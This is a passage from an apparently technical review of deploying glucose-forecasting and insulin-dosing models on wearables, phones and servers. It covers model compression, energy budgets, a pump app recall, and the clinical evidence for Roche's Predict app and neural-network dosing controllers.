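The forecast and its safeguards can run on the sensor, the pump, a phone or a company's servers. Worn devices have little memory and small batteries, while phones and servers depend on connections that can fail. Developers usually have to shrink a model to fit a worn device, and the smaller model may give different doses from the one they tested.

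### Where a forecast can run

The memory and delay figures in the table are typical orders of magnitude, and individual products differ.

| Location | Memory for a model | Energy | Delay | Where the data go | If a link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | tens to hundreds of kB | small battery that lasts one or two weeks | almost none | can stay on the body | forecasts continue, but alerts may not reach the wearer |
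| Pump | hundreds of kB or more | battery shared with the motor, radio and alarms | one short radio hop | can stay on the body | forecasts stop if the sensor link fails |
| Phone | gigabytes | recharged every day or so | one or two short radio hops | can stay on the phone | forecasts stop if the phone is flat or out of range |
| Cloud | practically unlimited | ample at the server, but the phone has to send the data | usually seconds or less | to a company's servers | forecasts stop without internet access |

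*Multiplier-less Neural Network Inference for Low-Power Embedded LSTMs* (Tena, Garnica and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of cloud computing as extra delay and energy use, weaker privacy for physiological data, and possible loss of connection. It cites estimates that sending the data adds 10–50% to the energy used for each prediction.

A 10-second delay hardly matters for glucose. At a rate of 2 mg/dL per minute, glucose changes by only 0.3 mg/dL in that time, but it changes by 120 mg/dL during an hour without a connection.

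Roche's SmartGuide Predict app needs an internet connection for forecasts, but the alarms for low and high glucose need only Bluetooth. This is a sensible division, because the alarms still work on a plane or in a mountain hut. However, the wearer loses advance warning of an overnight low while offline. The app has to make that obvious, or someone might take the absence of a warning to mean that no low is likely.

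Software that doses insulin automatically needs to run on a more dependable device than software that only displays glucose data. Control-IQ runs on the pump, so it can keep adjusting insulin when the phone is in another room. Loop runs on an iPhone, so automation stops if the phone's battery dies, although the pump can still deliver its programmed basal rate. A phone also runs many other programs, and its operating system may pause or close an app that isn't on screen.

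The cloud is better suited to slow work. For example, a server could analyze several weeks of records overnight and send the device a new estimate of insulin sensitivity. If the connection failed, the device would keep using the previous day's estimate, which is usually not much worse.

### The memory budget

A model's weights take up the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, so 10,000 weights need

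$$10{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 40 \text{ kB}$$

A network with 10,000 weights needs 10 kB of memory if each weight is stored in 8 bits. The smaller network that Khamesian and colleagues trained with GLIMMER is about this size and should fit on many low-power chips. TimesNet, a general-purpose forecaster in their comparison, has almost 19 million weights. It needs about 75 MB at 32 bits and 19 MB at 8 bits, so compression alone would not make it fit in a sensor. The two models' published errors for 60-minute predictions on OhioT1DM differ by only 0.5 mg/dL.

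The device also needs memory for its other software, intermediate results and past readings. One of GLIMMER's inputs is the average of the last 200 glucose readings, which cover almost 17 hours. Storing them takes only about 400 bytes. But if the device keeps them in memory that a restart erases, the model will lack a proper value for that input until the next day. A developer could easily miss this when testing on complete recorded data.

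### The energy budget

Forecasting itself can take remarkably little energy. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference*, describe a chip that predicts lows 30 minutes ahead and uses 11.3 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule) per forecast. At one forecast every 5 minutes, a day's forecasts use

$$288 \times 11.3 \text{ nJ} \approx 3{,}250 \text{ nJ} \approx 0.0033 \text{ mJ}$$

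Tena and colleagues measured the energy use of a small recurrent network with five LSTM units. Each forecast used 3,956 nJ on their own circuit and 34,763 nJ on an iPhone 13 Pro. The table compares these figures with rough assumptions about the energy used by a radio and a sensing circuit.

| Use of energy | Energy per day |
|---|---|
| Chip by Cheng and colleagues | 0.0033 mJ |
| Small recurrent network on a custom circuit | 1.1 mJ |
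| Same network on an iPhone | 10 mJ |
| Radio drawing 15 mW for 2 milliseconds, every 5 minutes | 8.6 mJ |
| Sensing circuit drawing 0.01 mW continuously | 864 mJ |

Under these assumptions, a single radio message uses about nine times as much energy as the chip's forecasts for a whole day, and continuous sensing uses far more than either. Sending fewer messages might therefore extend a sensor's life noticeably, but reducing the chip's 11.3 nJ further would not.

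The energy per forecast also leaves out what the chip uses between forecasts. Cheng and colleagues measured a power draw of 0.2 mW at the chip's lowest voltage and speed. If the chip drew that much all day, it would use about 17 joules, roughly five million times the energy of the forecasts. The designer therefore has to make sure the chip switches off after each forecast.

Tena and colleagues also tested a large network, with 500 layers and about a million weights, which used 11.69 joules per forecast on the phone. At 288 forecasts a day, that is about 3,400 joules, or 8% of the phone's full battery. On their custom circuit, it used 0.36 joules per forecast, or about 104 joules a day. A typical coin cell holds around 2,000 joules, so this network alone would empty it in under three weeks.

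### The t:connect recall

In May 2024, the FDA announced a Class I recall of version 2.7 of Tandem's t:connect iPhone app, which people use with the t:slim X2 insulin pump. According to the FDA's notice, the app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system restarted it each time. The restarts caused excessive Bluetooth communication with the pump, which drained the pump's battery sooner than the wearer would expect. When the battery runs out, the pump stops delivering insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths by mid-April 2024.

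A fault in the phone app stopped insulin delivery by making the pump use too much energy, even though the app did not run the Control-IQ controller and no forecast was wrong. If the radio normally accounts for 10% of a pump's energy use and its traffic rises tenfold, total use rises to 1.9 times the normal level, and a battery that should last seven days lasts less than four. Someone who charges the pump weekly would have no reason to check the battery midweek.

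A pump can limit how often it responds to a phone's requests and reserve enough charge for basal insulin and alarms. It can also warn the wearer early if its battery is draining faster than normal. Developers should test the whole system for days with a phone that crashes, reconnects or keeps repeating the same request, because a battery test under normal conditions would not reveal the drain this causes.

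### How developers shrink a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a common 8-bit scheme, the largest weight sets a step size *s*, and each weight *w* becomes a whole number *q* between −127 and 127:

$$s = \frac{\text{largest weight}}{127}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \text{stored weight} = s\,q$$

If the largest weight is 1, the step is about 0.0079. A weight of 0.3 rounds to 38 steps, or 0.299, which is close enough. A weight of −0.003 is less than half a step from zero, so it rounds to zero.

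If compression rounds a small weight to zero, and that weight carried the effect of insulin, the model's forecasts will no longer account for insulin. Its RMSE might hardly change, because short forecasts depend mostly on recent glucose readings. Developers can avoid this by using a separate step size for each group of weights, or by keeping more bits where small values matter. They can also simulate the rounding during training so that the other weights adjust to it.

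Pruning removes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. Removing 80% of 10,000 weights leaves 2,000, but the device then has to store the position of each remaining weight. At 1 byte for the value and 2 for the position, the total is 6 kB, compared with 10 kB for the full set. Removing whole units avoids this overhead. However, some units in a glucose model may be active only during rare events. Pruning could remove such a unit because its average contribution is small, even if the model relies on it to detect low glucose after exercise.

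In distillation, a developer trains a small model to copy the outputs of a larger one. The large model can label as many simulated situations as the developer wants, including ones that rarely occur in real records. However, the small model also copies the large one's mistakes, including any prediction that insulin raises glucose.

### A network without multipliers

Tena and colleagues went further than ordinary quantization. Much of a neural network's computation is multiplication, which a chip can replace with shifts and additions. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, or 8 + 4 + 1, so multiplying by 13 means adding 8, 4 and 1 times the input. Multiplying by 8 or 4 only shifts the input's binary digits to the left, as multiplying by 100 does in decimal. Each 1 in the binary weight requires one shift and one addition.

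The researchers limited each weight to three 1s in binary. The number 15, for example, is 1111, which has four 1s, so it is rounded to 16. The weights keep their 10-bit range, and small values are less likely to round to zero than they would be with very few bits. Storing the positions of the 1s instead of the number itself means the circuit does not have to search for them.

On data from the second group of people in OhioT1DM, the change reduced the energy per forecast from 4,950 to 3,956 nJ, a saving of 20%, though Tena and colleagues report it as 25%. They found that each multiplication used 0.00075 nJ less. With 2,340 multiplications per forecast, that accounts for less than 2 nJ, so nearly all of the saving must come from other parts of the circuit. The measurements are for a reprogrammable chip that the researchers used as a test platform, and a chip built for a wearable could give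 quite different results.

After compression, the network's 30-minute RMSE rose from 25.26 to 29.45 mg/dL. Tena and colleagues argue that the forecasts are still clinically useful because the share in Parkes zones A and B barely changed, from 98.21% to 98.07%. But the combined share is a weak test because it misses movement between the two zones, and about 4% of the forecasts moved from zone A to zone B. In the benchmark by Jeffries and colleagues, repeating the last reading gave a 30-minute RMSE of 26.3 mg/dL. The two studies used different glucose records, but the compressed network may be no better than repeating the last reading.

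For glucose forecasting, the energy saved does not seem worth the loss of accuracy. The method saves about 0.29 mJ a day, or less than two millionths of a coin cell's energy over a ten-day sensor life, and its errors are 17% larger. It makes more sense for networks that run thousands of times a second, such as those that process sound.

### Neural networks that copy a controller

The best clinical evidence on compressed models comes from the University of Virginia, where researchers trained neural networks to copy a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm. At every control step, MPC uses a program called a solver to find the best sequence of doses. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) explain why this is awkward on a small device. The solver approaches the answer through repeated iterations, each of which takes a lot of arithmetic.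 The number of iterations depends on the situation, so energy use and computing time vary. For simple models, engineers can calculate all the answers in advance as a set of linear formulas, but the set often becomes too large to store.

A network trained to copy a controller can calculate doses without a solver. The researchers run the original controller on a very large number of simulated situations, record the dose for each, and train the network to give the same dose from the same inputs. Each dose then takes one pass through the network, which always uses the same number of calculations.

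How well the network copies the controller depends heavily on the situations it is trained on. A person with diabetes spends many nights with steady glucose and little insulin on board, and comparatively few hours with glucose falling fast after a large bolus. If the network is trained on all the records, the common cases dominate the average error, so it will copy the controller well on steady nights and poorly during fast falls. Training on evenly spaced situations does not solve the problem either, because the controller's dose may be constant over a wide range and then change abruptly.

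Castillo and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two situations by both the inputs and the controller's doses. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{distance} = \sum_k a_k\,(\text{difference in input } k)^2 + b\,(\text{difference in dose})^2$$

The weights *a* and *b* set how much each difference counts. The method keeps a new situation only if its distance from every stored one exceeds a threshold. If two situations differ by 5 mg/dL of glucose and the controller gives the same dose in both, the method keeps only one. If the dose jumps from zero to 0.3 units between them, the method keeps both, so the network trains on more examples where a small change in glucose changes the dose.

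Selecting the data this way made the networks four times as accurate. The researchers suggest that it could also support a form of certification, since every possible situation should have a stored neighbor with nearly the same dose. But this only describes the training data. A network can match every stored dose and still be wrong between two of them, so a limit on the network's own error is still needed.

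The first clinical test was a randomized crossover trial, published in 2024, of a network called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 15 participants, who used the network for 18 hours and the original controller for a similar period. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that the sessions took place in a hotel. The network's training data came from about 4.5 million simulated days.

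Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The trial was too small and short to establish that the two were equally safe. A direct comparison of doses, with both programs running at the same time on the same inputs, was more useful. Their insulin rates differed by 0.031 units an hour on average. For someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an hour of that difference changes glucose by less than 2 mg/dL.

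The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate a dose, and the solver took 8.3. Both times are negligible when the next reading is 5 minutes away, and even a chip a thousand times slower would finish the solver's calculation in about 8 seconds. The network's smaller program and fixed number of calculations probably matter more than its speed.

### The miniature AIDANET

The Virginia group then built a smaller network for AIDANET, a system that can dose without the wearer announcing meals. Rodrigues and colleagues give its storage as 11 "Kb", compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, which makes it about 320 times smaller. The unit is most likely kilobytes, enough for roughly 11,000 8-bit weights. If it is kilobits, the network takes only about 1.4 kB.

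The researchers compared the smaller network's doses with those of the original algorithm on past data. AIDANET gives insulin in frequent tiny doses, and 99% of them differed by less than 0.0317 units. With the same correction factor of 50, one such difference changes glucose by at most 1.6 mg/dL. The doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

These results are good. If the system doses every 5 minutes, 1% is about three doses a day, but the figures do not show how large the differences in those doses were. Differences can also add up. Twelve consecutive doses that were each 0.0317 units too large would add 0.38 units in an hour, enough to lower glucose by 19 mg/dL, although the controller would react as glucose fell. Agreement below 70 mg/dL is probably the easiest to achieve, since both programs should give no insulin there. A harder test is a falling glucose of 110 mg/dL, where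 the decision whether to keep dosing may determine whether a low follows.

Six adults with type 1 diabetes then used the system. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, they spent about 36 hours at a hotel before a week at home with remote monitoring. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) compares the week at home with a week of their usual care, a commercial automated system.

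| | Usual care | Miniature AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 168.0 mg/dL | 161.3 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Time in range rose by about 45 minutes a day and time with low glucose by about 10 minutes. With six people, both differences could easily be due to chance. Time with low glucose averaged 1.6% on the system, well under the usual limit of 4%, and nobody had a serious adverse event.

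Participants also tried two ways of announcing meals for one day each. Time in range was 57.1% on the day they counted carbohydrates and 70.5% on the day they used a simplified "easy bolus". One day per person is too little data to rank the methods, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that cautious insulin settings and differences in food may have affected the results.

Only the dose comparison on past data tests the compression, because the trial compared AIDANET with other systems rather than the small network with the large one. Together, the trial and the dose comparison are reasonable evidence that a network of this size can copy a dosing algorithm closely enough for a supervised week at home. They provide little evidence about rare situations, which six people are unlikely to encounter in a week.

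### The decision-tree chip

Cheng and colleagues started from decision trees, which suit small hardware. An ordinary decision tree might test whether glucose is below 90 mg/dL and take different branches at 89 and 91, so a little sensor noise can reverse the forecast. In a probabilistic tree, a reading near the threshold has a probability close to one half of following either branch. The forecast combines the outcomes of all the paths, weighted by their probabilities.

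Each additional level doubles the number of paths, so calculating every path exactly takes much more computation as the tree gets deeper. The chip calculates the first three levels exactly and then sends pulses through the rest of the tree. At each node, a random number determines which way a pulse goes, and counters at the ends of the branches record where the pulses arrive. If 40 of 50 pulses end at "low", the estimated probability of "low" is 80%. The chip has room for 2,304 nodes and up to 12 levels, and stores each probability with only 4 bits.

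The inputs are two hours of glucose readings and their rates of change. The table compares the chip's results with those Cheng and colleagues list for earlier models. Sensitivity is the share of lows that the model predicts, and precision is the share of predicted lows that happen.

| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree chip | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.825 |
| Recurrent network | 84.1% | 65.6% | 0.737 |
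| Random forest | 89.6% | 38.9% | 0.542 |
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 36.0% | 0.508 |
| LSTM | 92.6% | – | – |

The F1 score combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The chip has the highest F1 because it raises few false alarms, but it also misses the largest share of lows. F1 weights false alarms and missed lows similarly. For a wearer with impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, a missed low is usually much worse than a false alarm, so a model with a lower F1 may be safer.

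The ranking is also uncertain because the earlier models come from separate studies with their own test data. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 two-hour windows from the 12 people in OhioT1DM and kept a fifth of the windows for testing. Their reported accuracy of 96.9%, together with the other figures, implies that about 9% of the test windows led to a low. The chip missed about 11 of these lows, which numbered only about 55. If 3% of windows led to a low and the chip made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall from 85.5% to about 64%.

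To test robustness, Cheng and colleagues added random noise of up to 20 mg/dL to the readings. The chip's F1 fell 4.1 to 16.1 times more slowly than that of ordinary decision trees and random forests. The researchers also removed readings at random and claim the same advantage for missing data in their abstract, but their detailed results give these figures only for noise. The comparison left out neural networks, which they rate as resistant to noise. The test also did not cover a compression low or a sensor that consistently reads too low.

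The chip's output also varies by chance. Judging by the energy figures, it sends about 50 pulses per forecast. A probability near 50% would then have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across runs on the same readings, so an alarm could sound in one run but not in the next. More pulses would reduce this variation, and the chip uses so little energy that the device could easily power them.

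### Testing the compressed model again

Compressing a model changes it, so the original's test results do not automatically apply to the compressed version. The developer should run both versions on the same inputs and compare every output. The compressed version should run on the actual device, because a desktop simulation may round numbers differently.

The average difference between two controllers' doses can hide a few large differences. Suppose two controllers each give 288 doses a day and agree exactly on 285, but one gives a full unit more on the other three. The average difference is only about 0.01 units, but if the three extra units come close together, they can lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. Developers should therefore report the largest difference for a single dose and for the total over several hours. They should also report differences separately for glucose near 70 mg/dL, for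 falling glucose and for the hours after a bolus.

No set of tests can cover every input, so the largest difference found may not be the largest possible. The separate dose limits have to prevent unsafe doses in the cases that testing missed.

Compression can change a model in ways that a comparison on ordinary records will not reveal. The insulin-response test is worth repeating after compression because rounding can remove small weights. Prediction intervals also need new margins. If compression raises the typical error from 25 to 29 mg/dL, intervals based on the original model's errors will be too narrow, and a dosing rule that relies on them will allow too much insulin.

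Numbers too large for their storage format are a further risk. A 10-bit format with seven bits after the binary point can represent values from −4 to about 3.99. If software divides glucose by 100 before storing it, a reading of 399 mg/dL fits but 400 does not. On many chips, the value wraps around to the other end of the range, and 400 mg/dL becomes −400. A controller would treat that as an extreme low and stop insulin for someone who urgently needs it. The usual remedy is to cap the number at the largest value the format allows. Testers should use the highest and lowest readings the sensor can send and the largest doses and meals the wearer can enter, because intermediate sums inside the network can overflow even when the inputs fit.

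The calculation has to finish on time even when the device is busiest. This is easier to check for a neural network with a fixed number of operations than for a solver, but the network still shares the processor with the radio, the alarms and the pump motor. The test should run all of these at once with a nearly empty battery. If the result is late, the device should discard it and use the fallback mode, since a dose based on an old reading could arrive after glucose has started to fall.

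## What simulations, trials and real-world use show

A forecast's effect on glucose control depends on how people and insulin pumps use it, which stored records cannot show. Developers therefore gather evidence in stages, starting with simulations, where mistakes harm no patients. Most machine-learning prediction models have not yet been tested in human trials.

### From stored records to everyday use

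| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | how close forecasts come to recorded glucose | what a different dose would have done |
| Replay | the likely effect of a changed dose on a real day | how the person would have reacted |
| Simulator | the effect of many doses, including dangerous ones | anything the equations omit |
| Supervised trial | whether the whole system works in people, with staff ready to step in | ordinary meals, sleep and forgetfulness |
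| Home trial | results in daily life for trained volunteers | rare harms and less motivated users |
| Use after release | problems among many kinds of users over years | what caused them, and often how many people were at risk |

Earlier stages of testing are still needed after later ones begin. Giving a volunteer ten times the right insulin dose to test a safeguard would be too dangerous, so the GlucOS researchers could run that test only on virtual people.

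### Simulators and replay

The best-known simulator of type 1 diabetes comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations describe how glucose moves from the gut into the blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the organs it acts on. A set of parameter values, such as insulin sensitivity and the speed of digestion, defines each virtual person.

The UVA/Padova simulator tests a controller by calculating a virtual person's glucose, adding sensor error and passing the reading to the controller. The controller returns a dose, which changes the next reading. Stored records cannot show this effect, because the recorded glucose stays the same whatever dose the software proposes. In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests before human trials of automated insulin delivery.

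Glucose is easier to predict in virtual people than in real ones. The recurrent networks that Lee and colleagues trained on virtual adults had a 30-minute RMSE of 11.57 mg/dL, while the best model on MetaboNet's real records had an RMSE of 20.0 mg/dL.

Simulation results are most misleading when a developer trains and tests a model on the same simulator. The virtual people in the test may be new, but they differ only in their parameter values and follow the same equations as those in training. A good score then shows that the model has learned those equations, including their errors about the body. If the simulated days contain no exercise, for example, the model never learns that exercise increases the effect of insulin, and the test never reveals the omission. Tuning a controller's settings on the simulator used to test it causes the same problem. A second simulator with different equations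 is a better test, but only a trial in people can show how well the model works in them. Developers trained the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas on simulated days, then compared it with the original controller in volunteers.

Replay stays closer to real life. The software fits a physiological model to one person's glucose, insulin and meal records and saves the difference between the recorded and modeled glucose. It then changes one input, reruns the model and adds the difference back. Suppose someone's glucose fell to 62 mg/dL at 3 a.m., but the fitted model gives 80, a difference of −18. If a 10-gram bedtime snack raises the model's value to 110, the replayed glucose is 92, which is no longer low.

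The part of the glucose record that the model cannot explain can depend on what the replay changes. For example, if the person woke with a glucose of 62 mg/dL and drank juice without logging it, the record contains an unexplained rise. The replay adds this rise even when the low no longer occurs, so the simulated glucose ends up too high. Prendin and colleagues reduced this problem by replaying only periods without further food or corrections.

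### The accuracy of Roche's Predict app

Roche has published evidence from several of these stages for one commercial forecaster, the Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app. The app uses three machine-learning models to warn of low glucose in the next 30 minutes, forecast glucose over the next two hours, and estimate the risk of low glucose during the seven hours after bedtime. Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App*, tested all three models on records from 306 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes.

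For the two-hour curve in Roche's app, 99.8% of forecasts were in zones A and B of the Parkes grid at 30 minutes, 98.7% at 60 and 96.3% at 120. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because repeating the last reading scored about as well at 60 minutes in Namazi and Shakeri's trials. Roche compared the app with a simple model that imitates how a wearer would extend the last 30 minutes of the curve. Roche's *Erweiterte Möglichkeiten des kontinuierlichen Glukosemonitorings mit einer prädiktiven App* (2025) reports that the app beat this model on every dataset, by most at two hours. If the model's forecast is close to a straight line, it was easy to beat, since a straight line did far worse at an hour than assuming no change in MetaboNet-Bench.

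The 30-minute warning caught 95.2% of lows, with a specificity of 98.9%, and came an average of 16.2 minutes before the low. Fast-acting sugar takes about that long to work, so the typical user would have to eat it at once, and warnings that came later than average would shorten a low instead of preventing it.

Overnight forecasts were much weaker. Herrero and colleagues give a sensitivity of 55.3%, a specificity of 91.6% and an accuracy of 86.5%. These three figures determine the share of nights with a low, *p*:

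$$0.553\,p + 0.916\,(1-p) = 0.865 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.14$$

Out of 1,000 nights, about 140 had a low. The overnight model warned of 78 of these, missed 62, and gave 72 false warnings. It was right on about 87% of nights, but a model that always predicted no low would have been right on 86%. The overnight model is still useful, because about half of its warnings were correct even though only one night in seven had a low. But someone who gets no warning cannot assume that the night is safe.

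The model also performed worse later in the night. Given one night with low glucose and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the night with the low 90% of the time for the first half of the night and 73% for the second half. Guessing would achieve 50%. Among pump users, the second-half figure was 64%, according to Roche.

These tests may not have been independent of the data used in development. Roche says it developed the features using data from 21 adults with type 1 and 59 with type 2 diabetes on injections, plus 226 pump users with type 1. Herrero and colleagues report the same numbers for the groups on which they evaluated the models. One description may be careless, but if the same records were used for both development and evaluation, the published accuracy is too high.

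### What the app tells people to do

The app's instructions recommend less action for predictions further ahead. Accu-Chek tells users to take 15 grams of carbohydrate immediately if a low is predicted within 30 minutes, then check again after 15 minutes. If the two-hour curve shows a low later than that, it advises them to prepare and watch without overreacting.

High glucose predicted within 30 minutes may justify a walk or a correction dose, unless an earlier bolus is still taking effect. Users are instructed not to act yet on a high predicted 31 to 120 minutes ahead, which keeps them from dosing insulin on the least accurate forecasts, where an error could cause a low. Most of the two-hour curve is therefore for awareness, and accuracy at 120 minutes is a poor guide to the safety of doses taken as instructed.

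The company has not always given the same guidance on how much of the forecast patients can act on. In *Clinical Usage and Potential Benefits of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Predict App*, Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024) told clinicians that patients could act directly on the next 45 minutes of the forecast. A patient who followed this advice might correct a high predicted 40 minutes ahead, which the app's instructions forbid.

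### The simulated benefit

Roche's researchers built digital twins, or models fitted to individual people, with the University of Virginia's replay simulator to estimate what the forecasts might achieve. *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* describes 204 twins based on 29,929 days of records. In the control arm, the twins responded to an ordinary CGM as treatment guidelines advise. In the other arm, they also had the three forecasts, and a model of user behavior determined their responses. The researchers tried three amounts of carbohydrate for each 30-minute warning.

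| Simulated treatment | Time below 70 mg/dL | Average glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CGM | 4.0% | 151.6 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 5 g per warning | 2.1% | 149.1 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 10 g per warning | 1.1% | 153.4 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 15 g per warning | 0.8% | 159.6 mg/dL |

Roche considers 10 grams the best balance. With that amount, time below 70 mg/dL fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 42 minutes a day, and time in range rose by 3.6 points. Low-glucose alarms fell by 67%, but this figure seems to count only the ordinary CGM alarms and not the new warnings, which also interrupt people.

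The app tells people to take 15 grams of carbohydrate, but the headline result is for 10 grams. In the simulation, taking 15 grams raised average glucose by 8 mg/dL compared with using an ordinary CGM.

Simulated benefits also depend heavily on what the warning is compared with. In an earlier simulation of 10 virtual adults, which Glatzer and colleagues cite, the 30-minute warning cut time below 70 mg/dL by 92% compared with no warnings, but by 47% compared with the ordinary alarms on every current CGM. The virtual adults ate 15 grams of carbohydrate at every notification, which real people would not do.

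The 204 twins came from REPLACE-BG, the trial that also supplied the pump users' records for the accuracy tests. If Roche developed the models on those records, as its German summary suggests, the simulation tested the forecasts on people whose data had already been used to develop the models.

### The 8,158 nights

The first evidence from customers appeared in 2026. Roche's *Control of nocturnal hypoglycemia by CGM-based AI-enabled nocturnal hypoglycemia prediction* summarizes an analysis of 249 app users who had used the overnight forecast at least once and had at least one low at night. The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* reports that the analysis covered 8,158 nights. The researchers compared nights when the user received a forecast with nights when the app generated none.

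The odds of low glucose were 20% lower with a forecast (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.95), and the odds of glucose under 54 mg/dL were 31% lower. The odds of high glucose were about the same (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.09), which is some evidence that people were not eating too much at bedtime to avoid lows.

A 20% reduction in the odds of a low means slightly less than a 20% reduction in nights with a low. If lows occur on 14% of nights, the odds are 0.14/0.86, or 0.163. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.130, which corresponds to 11.5% of nights. The forecast would then be associated with two or three fewer nights with a low in every 100.

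An effect of this size is plausible. If the model warns users of 55% of lows, as in the accuracy study, they would have to prevent about a third of those lows to produce this effect. But the researchers did not record what users did after a warning, so we don't know whether anyone ate a snack.

The main weakness is that nights were not randomly assigned to have a forecast or not. On nights without one, the user may have come home late, been drinking, been traveling or let the phone run out of battery. Alcohol and irregular meals cause lows, so these nights could be worse even if the forecast had no effect. Someone may also start using the feature after a bad week, when the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. The bias could also make the forecast look less effective than it is, if people ask for one mainly when they feel at risk. Comparing each person's nights with one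 another removes fixed differences between people, but not differences in one person's circumstances from night to night.

Separating the nights by predicted risk would better show whether the warnings cause the improvement. If they do, the improvement should appear almost entirely on nights when the app showed a high risk, because a low-risk forecast gives the user no reason to act. An equal improvement on low-risk nights would suggest that nights with a forecast have fewer glucose problems regardless of the warnings.

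Roche makes the app, and at least one author of the analysis, Timor Glatzer, was a Roche employee and shareholder when he wrote the 2024 guidance. Such ties are common in device research and do not make the result wrong, but Roche chose the comparison and stands to gain from it. Neale Cohen, a diabetes specialist at the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, told The Medical Republic that the simulation and the customer data "answer different questions" and that prospective research is still important.

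### A randomized test of bedtime advice

Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University used a design that avoids the problem of chosen nights. Their DailyDose app predicts the lowest glucose of the night and when it will occur, then recommends a snack whose carbohydrate, protein and fat content depends on that prediction. *Evaluation of a Prediction-Based Bedtime Intervention in Reducing Nocturnal Low Glucose* (Mosquera-Lopez, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this advice helps adults who inject insulin and already wear a CGM.

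Syfrah (2023) reproduces the trial's registry entry. The 21 participants each spent four weeks using the app and four weeks managing as usual, in random order, with a week between. The main outcome was the share of nights with at least two readings below 70 mg/dL in the eight hours after bedtime. Because each person's month with the app was assigned, disruptions such as a late party were about equally likely in either period.

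Randomization also accounts for regression to the mean. People needed at least two overnight lows in the previous 30 days to join, and many would have had fewer in the next month by chance alone, but that improvement affects both arms.

However, the trial tests the forecast and the snack together. An app that told everyone to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate every night might also prevent lows, though it would raise glucose and cause some weight gain, and a comparison with usual care can't rule this out. Isolating the forecast would require a third arm in which people ate the same amount of food on nights chosen without regard to risk. The trial is also small. Twenty-one people at 28 nights each provide 588 nights per arm, but nights from the same person are similar, so they provide less information than 588 independent nights would. With 16 secondary outcomes, at least one would be likely to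 look significant by chance even if the app had no effect.

### Seven trials of AI-assisted dosing

In their October 2026 review, Rodrigues and colleagues searched for every randomized trial of artificial intelligence in insulin management and found seven, published from 2020 to 2025. Two tested the University of Virginia's neural-network controllers, including the miniature AIDANET. The other five tested quite different things:

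| System and users | How it sets doses | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital advice, type 2 | machine-learning model | senior endocrinologists | time in range 76.4% vs 73.6% |
| Voice assistant, type 2 | fixed rules that clinicians approved | usual care | best dose after 15 days vs more than 56 |
| ABC4D, type 1 | adjusts doses from similar past meals | ordinary bolus calculator | time in range changed by +0.1 vs +1.9 points |
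| PEPPER, type 1 | similar past meals, plus predictive alerts and pump suspension | ordinary bolus calculator | time in range 62.5% vs 58.4% |
| Exercise-aware controller, type 1 | MPC with data from a smartwatch | simpler exercise-aware controller | time below 70 mg/dL 1.3% vs 2.5% |

The hospital system was not inferior to the endocrinologists over five days. The voice assistant's advantage was statistically significant, but none of the three differences in type 1 diabetes were statistically significant.

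The systems called "AI-assisted" here differ so much that the label is nearly useless for judging forecasts. The voice assistant applied a conventional dosing rule through an Amazon Alexa speaker, and its users probably did better because it adjusted their doses an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 in usual care. ABC4D and PEPPER use case-based reasoning, which finds similar past meals and adjusts the dose based on how those turned out. The two Virginia networks copy an existing controller, so they were meant to match it.

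None of the seven trials isolates the effect of a learned glucose forecast. Only the exercise trial clearly put a learned forecaster between the sensor and the pump. Its LSTM network could suspend insulin before a predicted low, but both arms used the same network, so the trial compared the controllers used with it. PEPPER tested a package that included predictive features and found no significant benefit.

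Users also did not always follow the bolus advisors. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and when they changed an ABC4D dose, they cut it by more. If people take less insulin because they distrust a recommendation, the trial's results reflect that distrust as well as the algorithm's performance. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that such systems depend on acceptance as much as on accuracy. They rated only one of the seven trials as having a low risk of bias. PEPPER lost many participants and stopped early because a device went out of production.

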